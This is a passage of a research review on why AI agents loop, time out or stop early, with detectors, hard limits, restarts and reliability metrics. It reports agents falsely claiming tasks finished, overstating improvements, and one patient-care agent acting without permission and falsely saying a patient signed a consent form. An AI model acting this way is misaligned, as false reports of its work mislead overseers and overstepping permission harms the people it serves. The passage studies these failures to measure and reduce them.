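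Neither study shows that 30 steps or a million tokens is enough in general. The office tasks were short, and the joint exercise used older, weaker models than today's. On a job that takes hundreds of steps, a limit of 30 would cut off every competent agent. A larger budget is most likely to help when agents are still succeeding, or their partial scores are still rising, just before the current limit. When all the successes came early, the remaining runs probably need something other than more time. A run that reaches the limit shows only that the agent had not succeeded by then.

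### Detecting repetition

Repetition detectors are easy to run because they need only the log, but their definitions of a loop differ. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. In its example, an agent has to count groups of online servers on a grid by finding an unvisited server and marking it. The agent runs the search three times without marking anything, so it gets the same coordinates each time.

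Comparing results as well as actions avoids the "head north" problem. But *DeLoop* labels a run as looping after even one repeat anywhere in it, while Seah and colleagues require three identical calls in a row and Ranaldi and colleagues require five. The three loop rates are therefore not comparable.

*TIDE* (2026) compares the states of the environment instead. An agent that returns to an earlier state has completed a cycle, which can be useful if it then tries another route. It is in a loop only if it immediately repeats the same cycle. This definition would catch the looping agent in the ten-file example, which a rule requiring identical consecutive actions would miss. State comparison is easiest in games and simulations, because log files and timestamps on a real computer can make every state look new.

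Exact repetition appears to account for only a small part of the runs that reach a limit. *WORLDBENCH* stops an agent after five identical actions in a row. Its other runs either finish normally or reach the step limit, so subtracting those two groups from the total gives the share that this rule stopped, which was between 1% and 8% depending on the model. The rule stopped 7% of EuroLLM-9B's runs, while 58% reached the step limit without triggering it.

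A looser rule catches more loops but also raises more false alarms. For example, an agent that checks every minute whether a long calculation has finished is correctly making the same call and getting the same answer. False alarms matter most when loops are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of loops and wrongly flags 5% of healthy runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain a loop, it raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

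*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, checks for loops in two stages. A simple rule flags repeated actions and recurring patterns of two to four actions. A model then reviews the situation, and the system intervenes only if the model confirms a loop or recommends a different strategy. During the intervention, the agent can't declare the task finished. This prevents an agent in a loop from declaring an unfinished task complete, but it would also delay an agent that had finished the work and was only checking it too often.

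*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a narrower rule for ending runs. If an agent submits at least three answers in a row without running any code between them, a model checks whether the answers are equivalent, and the run ends if they are. The rule can catch repeated answers that are worded differently, but not loops that occur before the agent submits anything.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) measures how well a detector catches a related problem, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same text within one reply. The detector flags a reply if it ends with at least three copies of the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens. On 81 human-labeled replies, about 88% of its flags were correct, and it caught 82% of the loops. Detecting loops in an agent's actions is probably harder, because whether an action is useful depends on its result.

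*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that models start repeating ideas before they repeat themselves word for word. The repeated words then attract more of the model's attention, which makes the loop harder to leave. The paper's method uses the model's internal activity to detect a loop before the repetition is visible. To limit false alarms, it bases its threshold on the highest values from normal replies. The paper also excludes loops of numbers, because calculations often require repetition. Developers who can use a model only through a company's service usually can't see this internal activity.

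After an alarm, the harness can warn the agent, restore an earlier state or end the run. If the alarm is false, a warning does little harm, but ending the run loses whatever the agent would have achieved. Making the model's output more random does not reliably get the agent out of a loop. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's randomness setting from 0.55 to 1.15 on the easier tasks, its number of distinct tool messages rose by about 142%, but its average score fell by about 39%.

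### Measuring progress from outside

Repetition detectors miss an agent that keeps doing new things to no effect. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) studied such an agent, which had six rounds to improve a website so that more simulated visitors would sign up. The number of sign-ups depended on features such as page size and the number of steps in the form, and the agent could not see how the simulation worked.

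After each round, one of three checks determined whether the change was kept: the agent's own report, a stronger model's review of the changes, or the measured number of sign-ups. Each version ran three times.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its changes brought no gain. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in the first three rounds, as the agent removed obstacles and added a clear button. It then added customer quotes and other standard marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91. Every round contained new work with a plausible explanation, so a search for repeated actions would probably have found none.

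| Check after each round | Harmful or useless changes accepted | Real improvements rejected | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The last row has a perfect record because its rule accepts a change only if sign-ups increase. The judge read the complete files and had instructions to be critical, but still made mistakes in both directions because it couldn't know how visitors would respond. It made no such mistakes on a second task, where the requirements were visible in the files. A model that reads the log may therefore be good enough to judge progress on a task with a clear specification, but not on one whose result depends on the outside world.

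The outside measurement kept bad changes from replacing good ones, but it did not improve the agent's ideas. Under each of the three checks, 56% of changes brought no gain. A harness could also use the measurement to end a run after several rounds without improvement, although Park and Choi did not test this. Such a rule would sometimes stop an agent doing useful preparation, such as reading code or building a tool, before any gain was measurable.

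The measurement also has to capture what the developer wants. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, sign-ups rose and the check accepted the change. The judge rejected it because it could let in unverified users, and a real company might well have preferred the judge's decision. The exact rates are very uncertain because each version had only three short runs, all with one agent model.

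Hidden tests could serve as progress checks on other tasks, but if their feedback is detailed, the agent might learn to satisfy the tests instead of doing the work. Park and Choi's results suggest that the agent may not need the details. Sign-ups averaged 110.0 when it learned only whether the check had accepted its change, close to the 113.0 with full figures.

### Telling agents the time

An agent that keeps track of time could drop a slow approach or save a usable partial result before time runs out. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) examined time tracking in negotiations limited to four, five or six minutes. Some agents learned the total limit only at the start, while others also saw the remaining time with every message. If models could track time by themselves, the extra information should make little difference. As the title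 indicates, their ability to adapt to a deadline was fragile.

*AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time, reports that they still fail even with timestamps. Besides knowing the time, an agent has to estimate how long the remaining work will take and change its plan accordingly. A related test, BAGEN, checks whether agents warn when they are unlikely to finish within their budget.

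A visible clock could cause an agent that underestimates its remaining time to submit unfinished work, replacing a timeout with a false finish. Training can have the opposite effect. According to *AgentTime*, the method in *Timely Machine* rewards models for using their whole budget. That makes sense when more work improves the answer, but a model trained this way may run close to the limit even when it could have stopped earlier.

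### Setting hard limits

A hard limit is the only one of these measures that stops every loop. It has to cover the whole cycle, including retries and calls to other agents, and the software has to enforce it without relying on the model. Limits on time, steps and cost catch different problems. A step limit won't stop a frozen command, and a token limit may take hours to stop an agent that mostly waits.

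A step limit can cut off runs that would have succeeded with more time. In *WORLDBENCH*, a limit of 10 steps instead of 30 would have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about 11 percentage points, while a limit of 30 instead of 50 barely lowered it. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend measuring success at several budgets first, then setting the limit above the point where more tokens stop helping.

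Static checks can find missing limits before the agent runs, but they also produce false alarms. Hou and colleagues' code analysis flagged 340 possible endless loops, of which 272 were harmless. After a language model filtered the list, 74 remained, and only 6 were false alarms. Adding a maximum number of retries usually takes a few lines of code, so a developer can reasonably spend some time investigating harmless cases.

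A harness that just stops at the limit may leave files half-edited or worse than they were an hour earlier. If it has saved the best version that passed an outside check, it can restore that version when time runs out. In Park and Choi's runs, the agent whose changes were kept or discarded based on its own reports reached an average peak of 95.0 sign-ups but ended at 76.7, so restoring the best version would have recovered about 18 sign-ups.

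## Why agents stop before the work is done

A hard limit has no effect on an agent that stops with most of its budget unused. In several tests from 2026, far more failed runs ended because the agent stopped than because it reached the limit, and a larger budget wouldn't have helped when the agent stopped on its own.

### Four kinds of early stop

In the ten-file project, the agent made a false finish when it corrected three files and reported all ten done. If it had said that it couldn't continue, it would have explicitly given up. If it had changed the other seven files with one hasty command and never looked at the result, its effort would have dropped late in the job, as it did for the *ChainWorld* agents that barely started a second desktop task.

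An agent can also stop because it predicts a result instead of testing it. It may assume that the tests would pass, or that a command would fail, and end the run without checking. This overlaps with the other kinds of stopping, because a wrong prediction leads to a false finish if the agent expected success, or to giving up if it expected failure.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, called this "premature disengagement". They tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and collected about 4,000 trajectories. (The abstract gives 4,018 and the results section 3,908.) They looked for three patterns, which they took as signs that a model was relying on its own reasoning instead of on feedback:

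- Analysis paralysis: the agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
- Rogue actions: the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the results.
- Premature disengagement: the agent ends the task because of what it expects to happen. In one example, it can't find a file, apologises that it needs outside help, and ends the run.

A language model gave each trajectory a single "overthinking" score from 0 to 10 that covered all three patterns, so the results don't show how often agents disengaged. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2. Models with higher scores repaired fewer programs, but this doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because an agent that is already failing may plan more and give up sooner.

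More reasoning didn't always mean more overthinking. OpenAI's o1 had an overthinking score of 2.4 at high reasoning effort and 2.8 at low effort. When o1 used its built-in method of calling tools, its score fell from 2.4 to about 1, and the share of problems it solved rose from 29% to 48%. Some of the overthinking and failures may therefore have come from how the harness connected the models to their tools.

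Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models also stop early, but they usually hand something in first.

### Stopping after a hand-in

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) studied two tests that grade an agent's work many times during a run. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or developing a model, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models attempted each task three times, and 665 runs had complete records. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Its public records cover 1,517 runs by nine models, and 724 of those runs have every grade recorded. Both tests count only a run's best submission, so an agent can't lower its score by continuing.

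On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53% of the limit. FrontierSWE doesn't record why runs end, but nearly all of these runs ended soon after a graded submission, so the agents probably submitted their work and stopped.

Zheng and colleagues found that agents were more likely to stop soon after a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. They compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. The run that had improved more recently was more likely to stop, but recent improvement made no difference once the analysis included the time since the last submission. On AutoLab, only 26% of the submissions just before a stop set a new best score, compared with 47% of the other submissions in the same runs. Running out of ideas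 does not seem to explain these patterns, since it would lead to most stops coming after a long stretch without improvement. Agents with low scores were also about as likely to stop as agents with high ones.

To estimate what the agents lost by stopping, the researchers looked at runs that were still working and had a score within 5 points of the stopped run. By the deadline, these runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. A stopped agent might have gained less, because an agent that continues may have a better idea than one that stops. But stricter matching on AutoLab, which also accounted for recent progress, gave gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points.

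### Headroom and when to stop

An agent should sometimes stop before using its whole budget, because more time helps little once its work is nearly as good as it can get. Zheng and colleagues measure how much a run could still improve by its headroom, the gap between its best score and a reference level for the task, such as the score of good runs by other models.

After a long time without improvement, a run was less likely to reach a new best score in its next step, although this effect was weak on AutoLab. The size of the next improvement depended on how much room the run had left to improve, not on how long it had gone without improving. When one run was 10 points behind another by the same model, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

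Two runs by the model GLM-5.2 had each used 35% of the budget and gone about 10% of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points went on to gain 22.7 more, while the run with 91 points gained only 1.0. A rule that stops runs after a certain time without improvement would have treated them the same.

A better rule is to continue if the chance of an improvement in the next step, multiplied by its expected size, is greater than the cost of the step. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reference level is 90 points and an improvement closes half the remaining gap on average. The chance of an improvement in the next step is 10% just after the last one and 6% in a run that has stalled. Each step costs the equivalent of 0.5 points.

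| Run | Score | Headroom | Chance of improvement | Expected size | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind and stalled | 60 | 30 | 6% | 15 | 0.90 | Continue |
| Ahead and just improved | 85 | 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 | Stop |

With these numbers, another step is worth taking if the run has more than about 17 points of headroom, and not if it has less than 10. In between, it is worth taking only if the run has just improved.

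Zheng and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their proof assumes that the chance of an improvement never rises as a run gets older or stays stalled for longer, and that the expected size of an improvement depends only on headroom and never falls as headroom grows. In their data, accounting for the time since the last improvement changed the decision at 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE.

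They then built a controller that checks each run after every 2.5% of the budget. It uses the 75th percentile of other models' final scores as the reference level and looks up how much those models gained from a similar position. If the expected gain is too small for the time it would take, the controller ends the run. If the agent quits by itself, the controller starts a new run.

When the controller used half a budget per task on average, it scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 points higher on FrontierSWE than the best simpler rules did in the same time. A version based on the time since the last improvement instead of headroom gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points. The controller needs other models' results on the same task, which test developers often have but someone giving an agent a new job usually doesn't.

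### Larger jobs and half-finished cases

AutoLab's tasks have no fixed end, so it can be hard to tell whether an agent stopped too soon. Other tests have a definite list of required work.

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) created 1,050 business tasks of increasing size, such as publishing linked documents or booking passengers and their baggage. They measured size by the number of tokens a scripted solution exchanged with its tools, which ranged from under 64,000 to about a million. They allowed more tool calls for larger tasks, up to 1.5 times as many as the scripted solution used.

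Five models attempted every task. In failed runs that ended with a final answer, two of the models left more of their allowance unused as the tasks grew. The table gives medians for those runs.

| Task size | Gemini 3.8 Flash: goals completed | Gemini 3.8 Flash: allowance unused | GPT-5.6 Sol: goals completed | GPT-5.6 Sol: allowance unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64,000 tokens | 67% | 18% | 67% | 9% |
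| Up to 256,000 | 25% | 45% | 46% | 15% |
| Up to 1 million | 1% | 96% | 17% | 54% |

Across all five models, about 36% of runs on the largest tasks ended with less than a quarter of the goals completed and more than half the allowance unused, compared with 0.5% on the smallest tasks. Early stopping isn't inevitable on large tasks, though. Grok 4.6 completed 73% of the goals in the largest group. In one successful run, it made 256 bookings with 3,571 tool attempts and kept going even though 170 of them returned errors.

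*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents that help patients get care, using 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In one, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order the walker. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, with up to 150 actions per run.

Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 did not achieve everything the case required. In 744 of these (71%), the agent closed the case before finishing the required work, and only 219 runs reached the action limit. The agents could see how many actions they had left. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had performed at least one operation, such as placing an order or sending a form.

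Reviewers found that 717 closing summaries clearly claimed the case was complete, but in 233 of those runs (32%) it was not. The exact share is uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of its clear claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%.

*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) introduced WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks. Eight models that can read text and images controlled a robot by choosing one command at a time. In 279 of the 480 runs, the agent declared the task finished, but it had succeeded in only 41 of those.

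Only some of the other 238 agents stopped early. When agents falsely declared success, the median share of the budget they had used was 15% for Jev-1.14.0 and 19% for Gemini-Decision-1, but 71% for GPT-6-Astra, 87% for Claude Fable 5.2 and at least 93% for the other four models. An agent that falsely declares success on its last permitted command has not stopped early, because it has no budget left.

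The two models that stopped earliest also used a simpler interface than the others, with a fixed menu of commands, so the difference may not come from the models alone. Qwen3.8-27B used a large share of its budget, but about 70% of its decisions contained no valid command, so it wasn't necessarily working steadily.

### Why tests disagree about timeouts and early stops

The table compares how failed runs ended in five tests.

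| Test | Budget per run | Failed runs that reached the limit | Failed runs that the agent ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Codoku* | 1 hour, $15 or 128 requests | 89% | 7% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | 90 minutes | 79% | 19% |
| WorldLeague | 10 to 342 commands, depending on the task | 46% | 54% |
| *BABA-Bench* | 150 actions | 21% | 71% |
| *SkillHorizon* | Up to 1.5 times the scripted solution's tool calls | 6% | 91% |

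One reason for the difference is that some benchmarks set more generous budgets for their tasks than others. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* adjusted its tasks to be hard within a 90-minute limit. In *BABA-Bench*, by contrast, runs that completed the case without breaking a rule averaged 56 steps, just over a third of the limit. Successful runs in *SkillHorizon* typically used about 10% more tool calls than the scripted solution.

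Feedback probably also affects when agents stop. *Codoku*'s checker showed agents that the puzzle was still unsolved. The agents in *BABA-Bench* never saw the list of required outcomes and could easily close a case without noticing that something was missing. AutoLab's tasks are open-ended, so no result marks them as finished, and any submission can look like a good place to stop.

Missing feedback can also keep an agent working for too long. On one WorldLeague task, GPT-6.1-Sol put an object in place and declared the task finished after 41 decisions. When the researchers hid the messages about whether each command had worked, the run continued to its limit of 52 decisions without a confirmed placement. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance could explain the difference.

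The type of task also affects the count. A business case has many separate parts that an agent can overlook, whereas a puzzle is either solved or unsolved. Some tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* are games that the agent can't realistically finish, so they normally end in a timeout.

The harness can change the result even when the model and tasks stay the same. When Liu and colleagues repeated 50 financial tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the success rate rose from 18% to 84%, and failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The tools, the service that ran the model and the handling of its context all changed together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

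Harnesses also handle stops differently. Some end the run at the first reply without a tool call. Others don't let the agent stop, so their unfinished runs all end at the limit or with a technical fault.

The choice of model can also affect whether an agent stops early. In *BABA-Bench*, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the action limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. None of these studies varied the budget, feedback, task type and harness one at a time, so they cannot show how much each one contributes.

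### What makes agents stop

Developers and researchers have several explanations for early stopping, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Agents that stop early often seem to believe, or at least write, that they are done. On AutoLab, 87% of the agents that stopped claimed in their last message that the work was complete. These claims don't prove that the agents stopped for that reason, but an experiment by Vasudevan and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They gave two models a verified list of steps for each case, and the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2.

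Without the list, Gemini 3.7 Flash ended 87 of its 141 runs with outcomes missing. With the list, at most 12 runs ended that way. Most of its early stops therefore happened because it lacked information about what was left to do, rather than because of a fixed tendency to quit after a certain amount of work. The list both supplied missing information and served as a checklist, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

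Many of the stops in *SkillHorizon* can't be explained by a nearly full context or by compaction removing part of the task, though either might cause an agent to stop. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 pages but submitted a final answer after publishing 11. It had used 172 of its 1,715 tool attempts, and no compaction had taken place. The harness in *BABA-Bench* gave agents an updated file of everything they had learned, but most incomplete runs still ended early.

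In *SkillHorizon*, runs with at least one compaction completed 71% of their goals, compared with 37% for runs without any. An agent that stops early never fills enough of its context to need compaction, so the difference doesn't mean that compaction helps.

Agents might stop early because the model learned in training to save time or money. On AutoLab, only 3% of agents that stopped mentioned time in their final message, and agents checked the clock in only 10% of runs. It is therefore unlikely that they deliberately weighed the time or money left, but a learned habit could still affect when they stop without appearing in the text.

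GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21% of their AutoLab budgets, and they gained the most points per hour of work. That comparison favours agents that stop early, because most of the gains come early in a run. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over the same early part of the budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still ranked first and third, so they do work quickly. None of these studies tested whether agents stop early because of cost. Researchers could do so by telling agents that time is free in some runs and expensive in others.

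Training may teach agents to stop early. If most training tasks end when the model submits an answer, the model could learn to treat a submission as the end of the job. Rewards that favour short runs could have a similar effect. This would fit the results on AutoLab, where agents stopped after submitting work whether or not it was an improvement. It remains a conjecture, because none of the studies here compared the same model trained with different rewards.

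There is better evidence that the examples a model imitates can make it stop early. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) found that a small model trained only on the opening parts of long runs tended to stop too soon. It is not known whether something similar happened when the leading commercial models were trained.

### When an agent should stop

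An agent should stop if the task is impossible, if it lacks a permission it can't get, or if more work isn't worthwhile. It should then report honestly what is done, what is missing and why. It should never claim to have finished when it hasn't, because that hides the missing work from the person who could deal with it.

The tests in this section give little evidence of whether agents recognise an impossible task, because *SkillHorizon*, *BABA-Bench* and WorldLeague all checked that their tasks could be solved. An agent that never gave up would lose nothing in these tests, but outside them it could spend hours looking for a file that doesn't exist. Zheng and colleagues cite the budget test BAGEN as evidence that agents do keep spending on doomed tasks. A fairer test would mix possible and impossible tasks, and count both giving up on a possible task and persisting with an impossible one as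 errors.

Persistence can also do harm. Of the 921 *BABA-Bench* runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a rule along the way, most often by acting without permission they needed. These runs averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for runs that followed the rules. Harder cases explain part of that difference, because when the same model handled the same case, the run that broke a rule was only about six steps longer.

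In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and falsely said that he had signed a consent form for it. The agent should have asked him for permission and, if he refused, left that part of the work undone. An instruction to keep going until every outcome is complete could make violations like this more common.

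### Restarting after an early stop

If an agent stops early, the harness can start a fresh run with the remaining time and keep the better result. Zheng and colleagues tested this by combining recorded runs, following each one that ended early with another run of the same model on the same task, up to the original deadline. This raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE.

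Restarting the agents helped mainly because they used time that would otherwise have gone unused. The extra work averaged 26% of a task's budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. Models that stopped early gained the most. On AutoLab, restarting added 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Restarting an agent that is still working is much less useful. Adding a rule that also restarted runs after 20% of the budget without improvement lowered scores by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. The new run has to rebuild whatever the old one had achieved, and the old one may have been about to make a large improvement.

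The harness also has to keep the best submission from all attempts. When it kept the last attempt's final result instead, restarting scored 7.7 points worse than a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 points worse on FrontierSWE.

These results assume that an agent with less time left would work the same way as the recorded one, which is plausible because agents rarely check the clock. Restarting also requires a clean copy of the environment. This is easy to arrange for a programming task, but a harness can't undo a sent email or a completed delivery.

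### Refusing the stop

The harness can instead tell the agent to keep working. This preserves its progress, but there is less evidence that it helps. Zheng and colleagues mention a test called Infrathon, in which the harness pushed agents to continue after they declared their work complete. Scores rose by 7% to 25%, but only in three selected runs.

In another test, EdgeBench, agents cannot choose to stop. Between 31% and 43% of the progress models made from hour 2 to hour 12 came after hour 6, so late work can be worthwhile. EdgeBench has no matching version in which agents could stop, so the benefit of preventing them from stopping is unclear.

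Asking an agent to confirm that it has finished may not get it to resume work. When GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its answer after 11 of 81 pages, the *SkillHorizon* harness asked it to confirm, and the agent submitted another final answer without using any tools. Forcing an agent to continue can also make it loop, as happened in the joint government test when a run continued after the agent had tried to give up.

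The matched AutoLab runs don't settle whether refusing to let an agent stop works better than restarting it, either. They show what agents gained when they chose to continue, but an agent forced to continue may spend the time repeating checks. A direct comparison would save each run's state when the agent stops, then refuse to let one copy stop and give a restart the same amount of time.

### Checking what is missing

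A completion check tests the work before the harness accepts the stop, and reports to the agent what is still missing. In the ten-file project, a search for files that still contain the old waiting time would catch the agent that stopped after three files. In *SkillHorizon*, 656 runs completed at least three-quarters of their goals but not all. Some of those runs might have been finished if the agent had just been given a list of the open goals.

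None of the studies in this section compared the same agents with and without such a check. The experiment in *BABA-Bench* suggests that one could help a lot, because the same models finished nearly every case when they were given the verified steps. But a list of steps helps an agent more than a message that something is missing. The developer also has to know the requirements in advance to write the check, and in patient advocacy, finding them out is part of the job.

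The check should allow the agent to report that a requirement is impossible. Otherwise it has the same weakness as refusing every stop.

### Training agents to persist

Dang and colleagues show how training can make an agent stop too early or too late. They trained four versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate a stronger model's successful and unsuccessful moves in completed command-line runs. Each version learned from the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each example. The researchers then gave every version eight attempts at each task in another test.

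| Tokens kept from each example | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 5 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 6 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 4 |

Longer examples helped at first, partly because they showed the model how to recover from errors. The number of successful attempts that included a recovery rose from 61 with the shortest examples to 82 with 12,000 tokens. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens added only one more such attempt. It also lengthened successful runs from an average of 10.8 rounds of interaction to 12.7, and the model solved three fewer tasks. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence.

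The agents may have taken a slower route or checked their work too often; the results don't show that they spoiled work they had already solved. But unnecessary steps can spoil correct work. In the earlier recovery calculation, an agent had a 1% chance of spoiling correct work at each step and a 10% chance of repairing wrong work. If this agent finishes a task correctly and then works for another 20 steps, the chance that the result is correct falls to about 92%. Restoring the best saved version, as a harness can do after a timeout, removes this risk for files and programs.

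Selecting among the long examples worked better than using all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained the model on short openings, then on the continuations to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. With examples of up to 16,000 tokens, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts rose from 9 to 14. Even with half of the long examples, the model succeeded 122 times. Larger models may need a different balance, and the right amount of persistence probably also depends on how often the agent's real tasks are impossible.

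## How reliability studies count and classify these failures

Two of the models that Dang and colleagues trained succeeded on almost the same number of attempts, but one solved six tasks every time and the other only four. They look about equally reliable if a study counts successful attempts, but not if it counts tasks solved every time.

### Success once and success every time

The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 60%, and so does an agent that solves each task in 60% of attempts. A company could skip checking the first agent's work on the tasks it always solves, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

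Another measure, pass^k, distinguishes between these agents. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. (Pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k.) Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench's result for GPT-4o, which completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts.

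If every task were equally hard, the second figure would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. It is much higher because pass^k raises each task's success rate to the power k before averaging, and the easy tasks raise the average. The table shows three invented agents with the same pass@1, assuming that attempts at a task are independent.

| Success rate on each task | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
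| 60% on every task | 60% | 22% | 2% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 60% | 38% | 22% |
| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The lowest possible pass^k is therefore the average success rate to the power k. Real agents fall between the extremes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran three models 50 times on each of 200 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 tasks had mixed results, and the other 77 to 106 gave the same result all 50 times.

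Researchers also have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

### Credit for unfinished work

Partial credit separates near misses from runs that achieved nothing, but the number of near misses depends on what earns credit. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), 473 of 834 attempts at τ²-bench tasks failed. The agent made more than half of the required tool calls correctly in 67% of these failures, but left the environment in the right state in only 7%.

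Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six weighted subtasks. In repairing a slow database query, for example, finding the cause counts for 25% of the credit, a working fix for 35%, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests for 20% each. An agent that finds the cause and then stops gets 25% of the credit even though the query is still slow.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

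In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures in four groups, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models on 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

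| Group | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar actions and use similar resources | Whether the consistent result is a success |
| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | How low success was to begin with |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence after a run matches the result | Why the run failed |
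| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Violations that the model acting as judge overlooks |

Each task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2. A task with no successes also scores 1, so an agent that fails every task is rated perfectly consistent, and the score means little without pass@1.

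The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate, because an average could hide disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, and it lagged behind accuracy on both. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when given the same instruction in different words. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

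The predictability results are relevant to false finishes. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling which of their own runs had failed. A developer could therefore use these agents' stated confidence to estimate roughly how many runs failed, but it would be little help in identifying which ones. None of the twelve measures distinguishes between timeouts, early stops and incorrect submissions.

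### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

With the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The slight rise on very long tasks may come from measuring length by the time people need. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest groups, partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document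 tasks.

Despite the paper's title, its main results are pass@1 scores. The paper defines pass^k but doesn't report it in its tables, so a model's "reliability rank" is based on its single-attempt success on very long tasks.

The paper also concludes that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, but its two examples are weak models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, should have solved 33% of long tasks if each long task were equivalent to four short ones, which is a guess. It solved 22%. The same calculation predicts 74% for DeepSeek V3, but it solved 85%, and two of the other three strongest models also did better than predicted.

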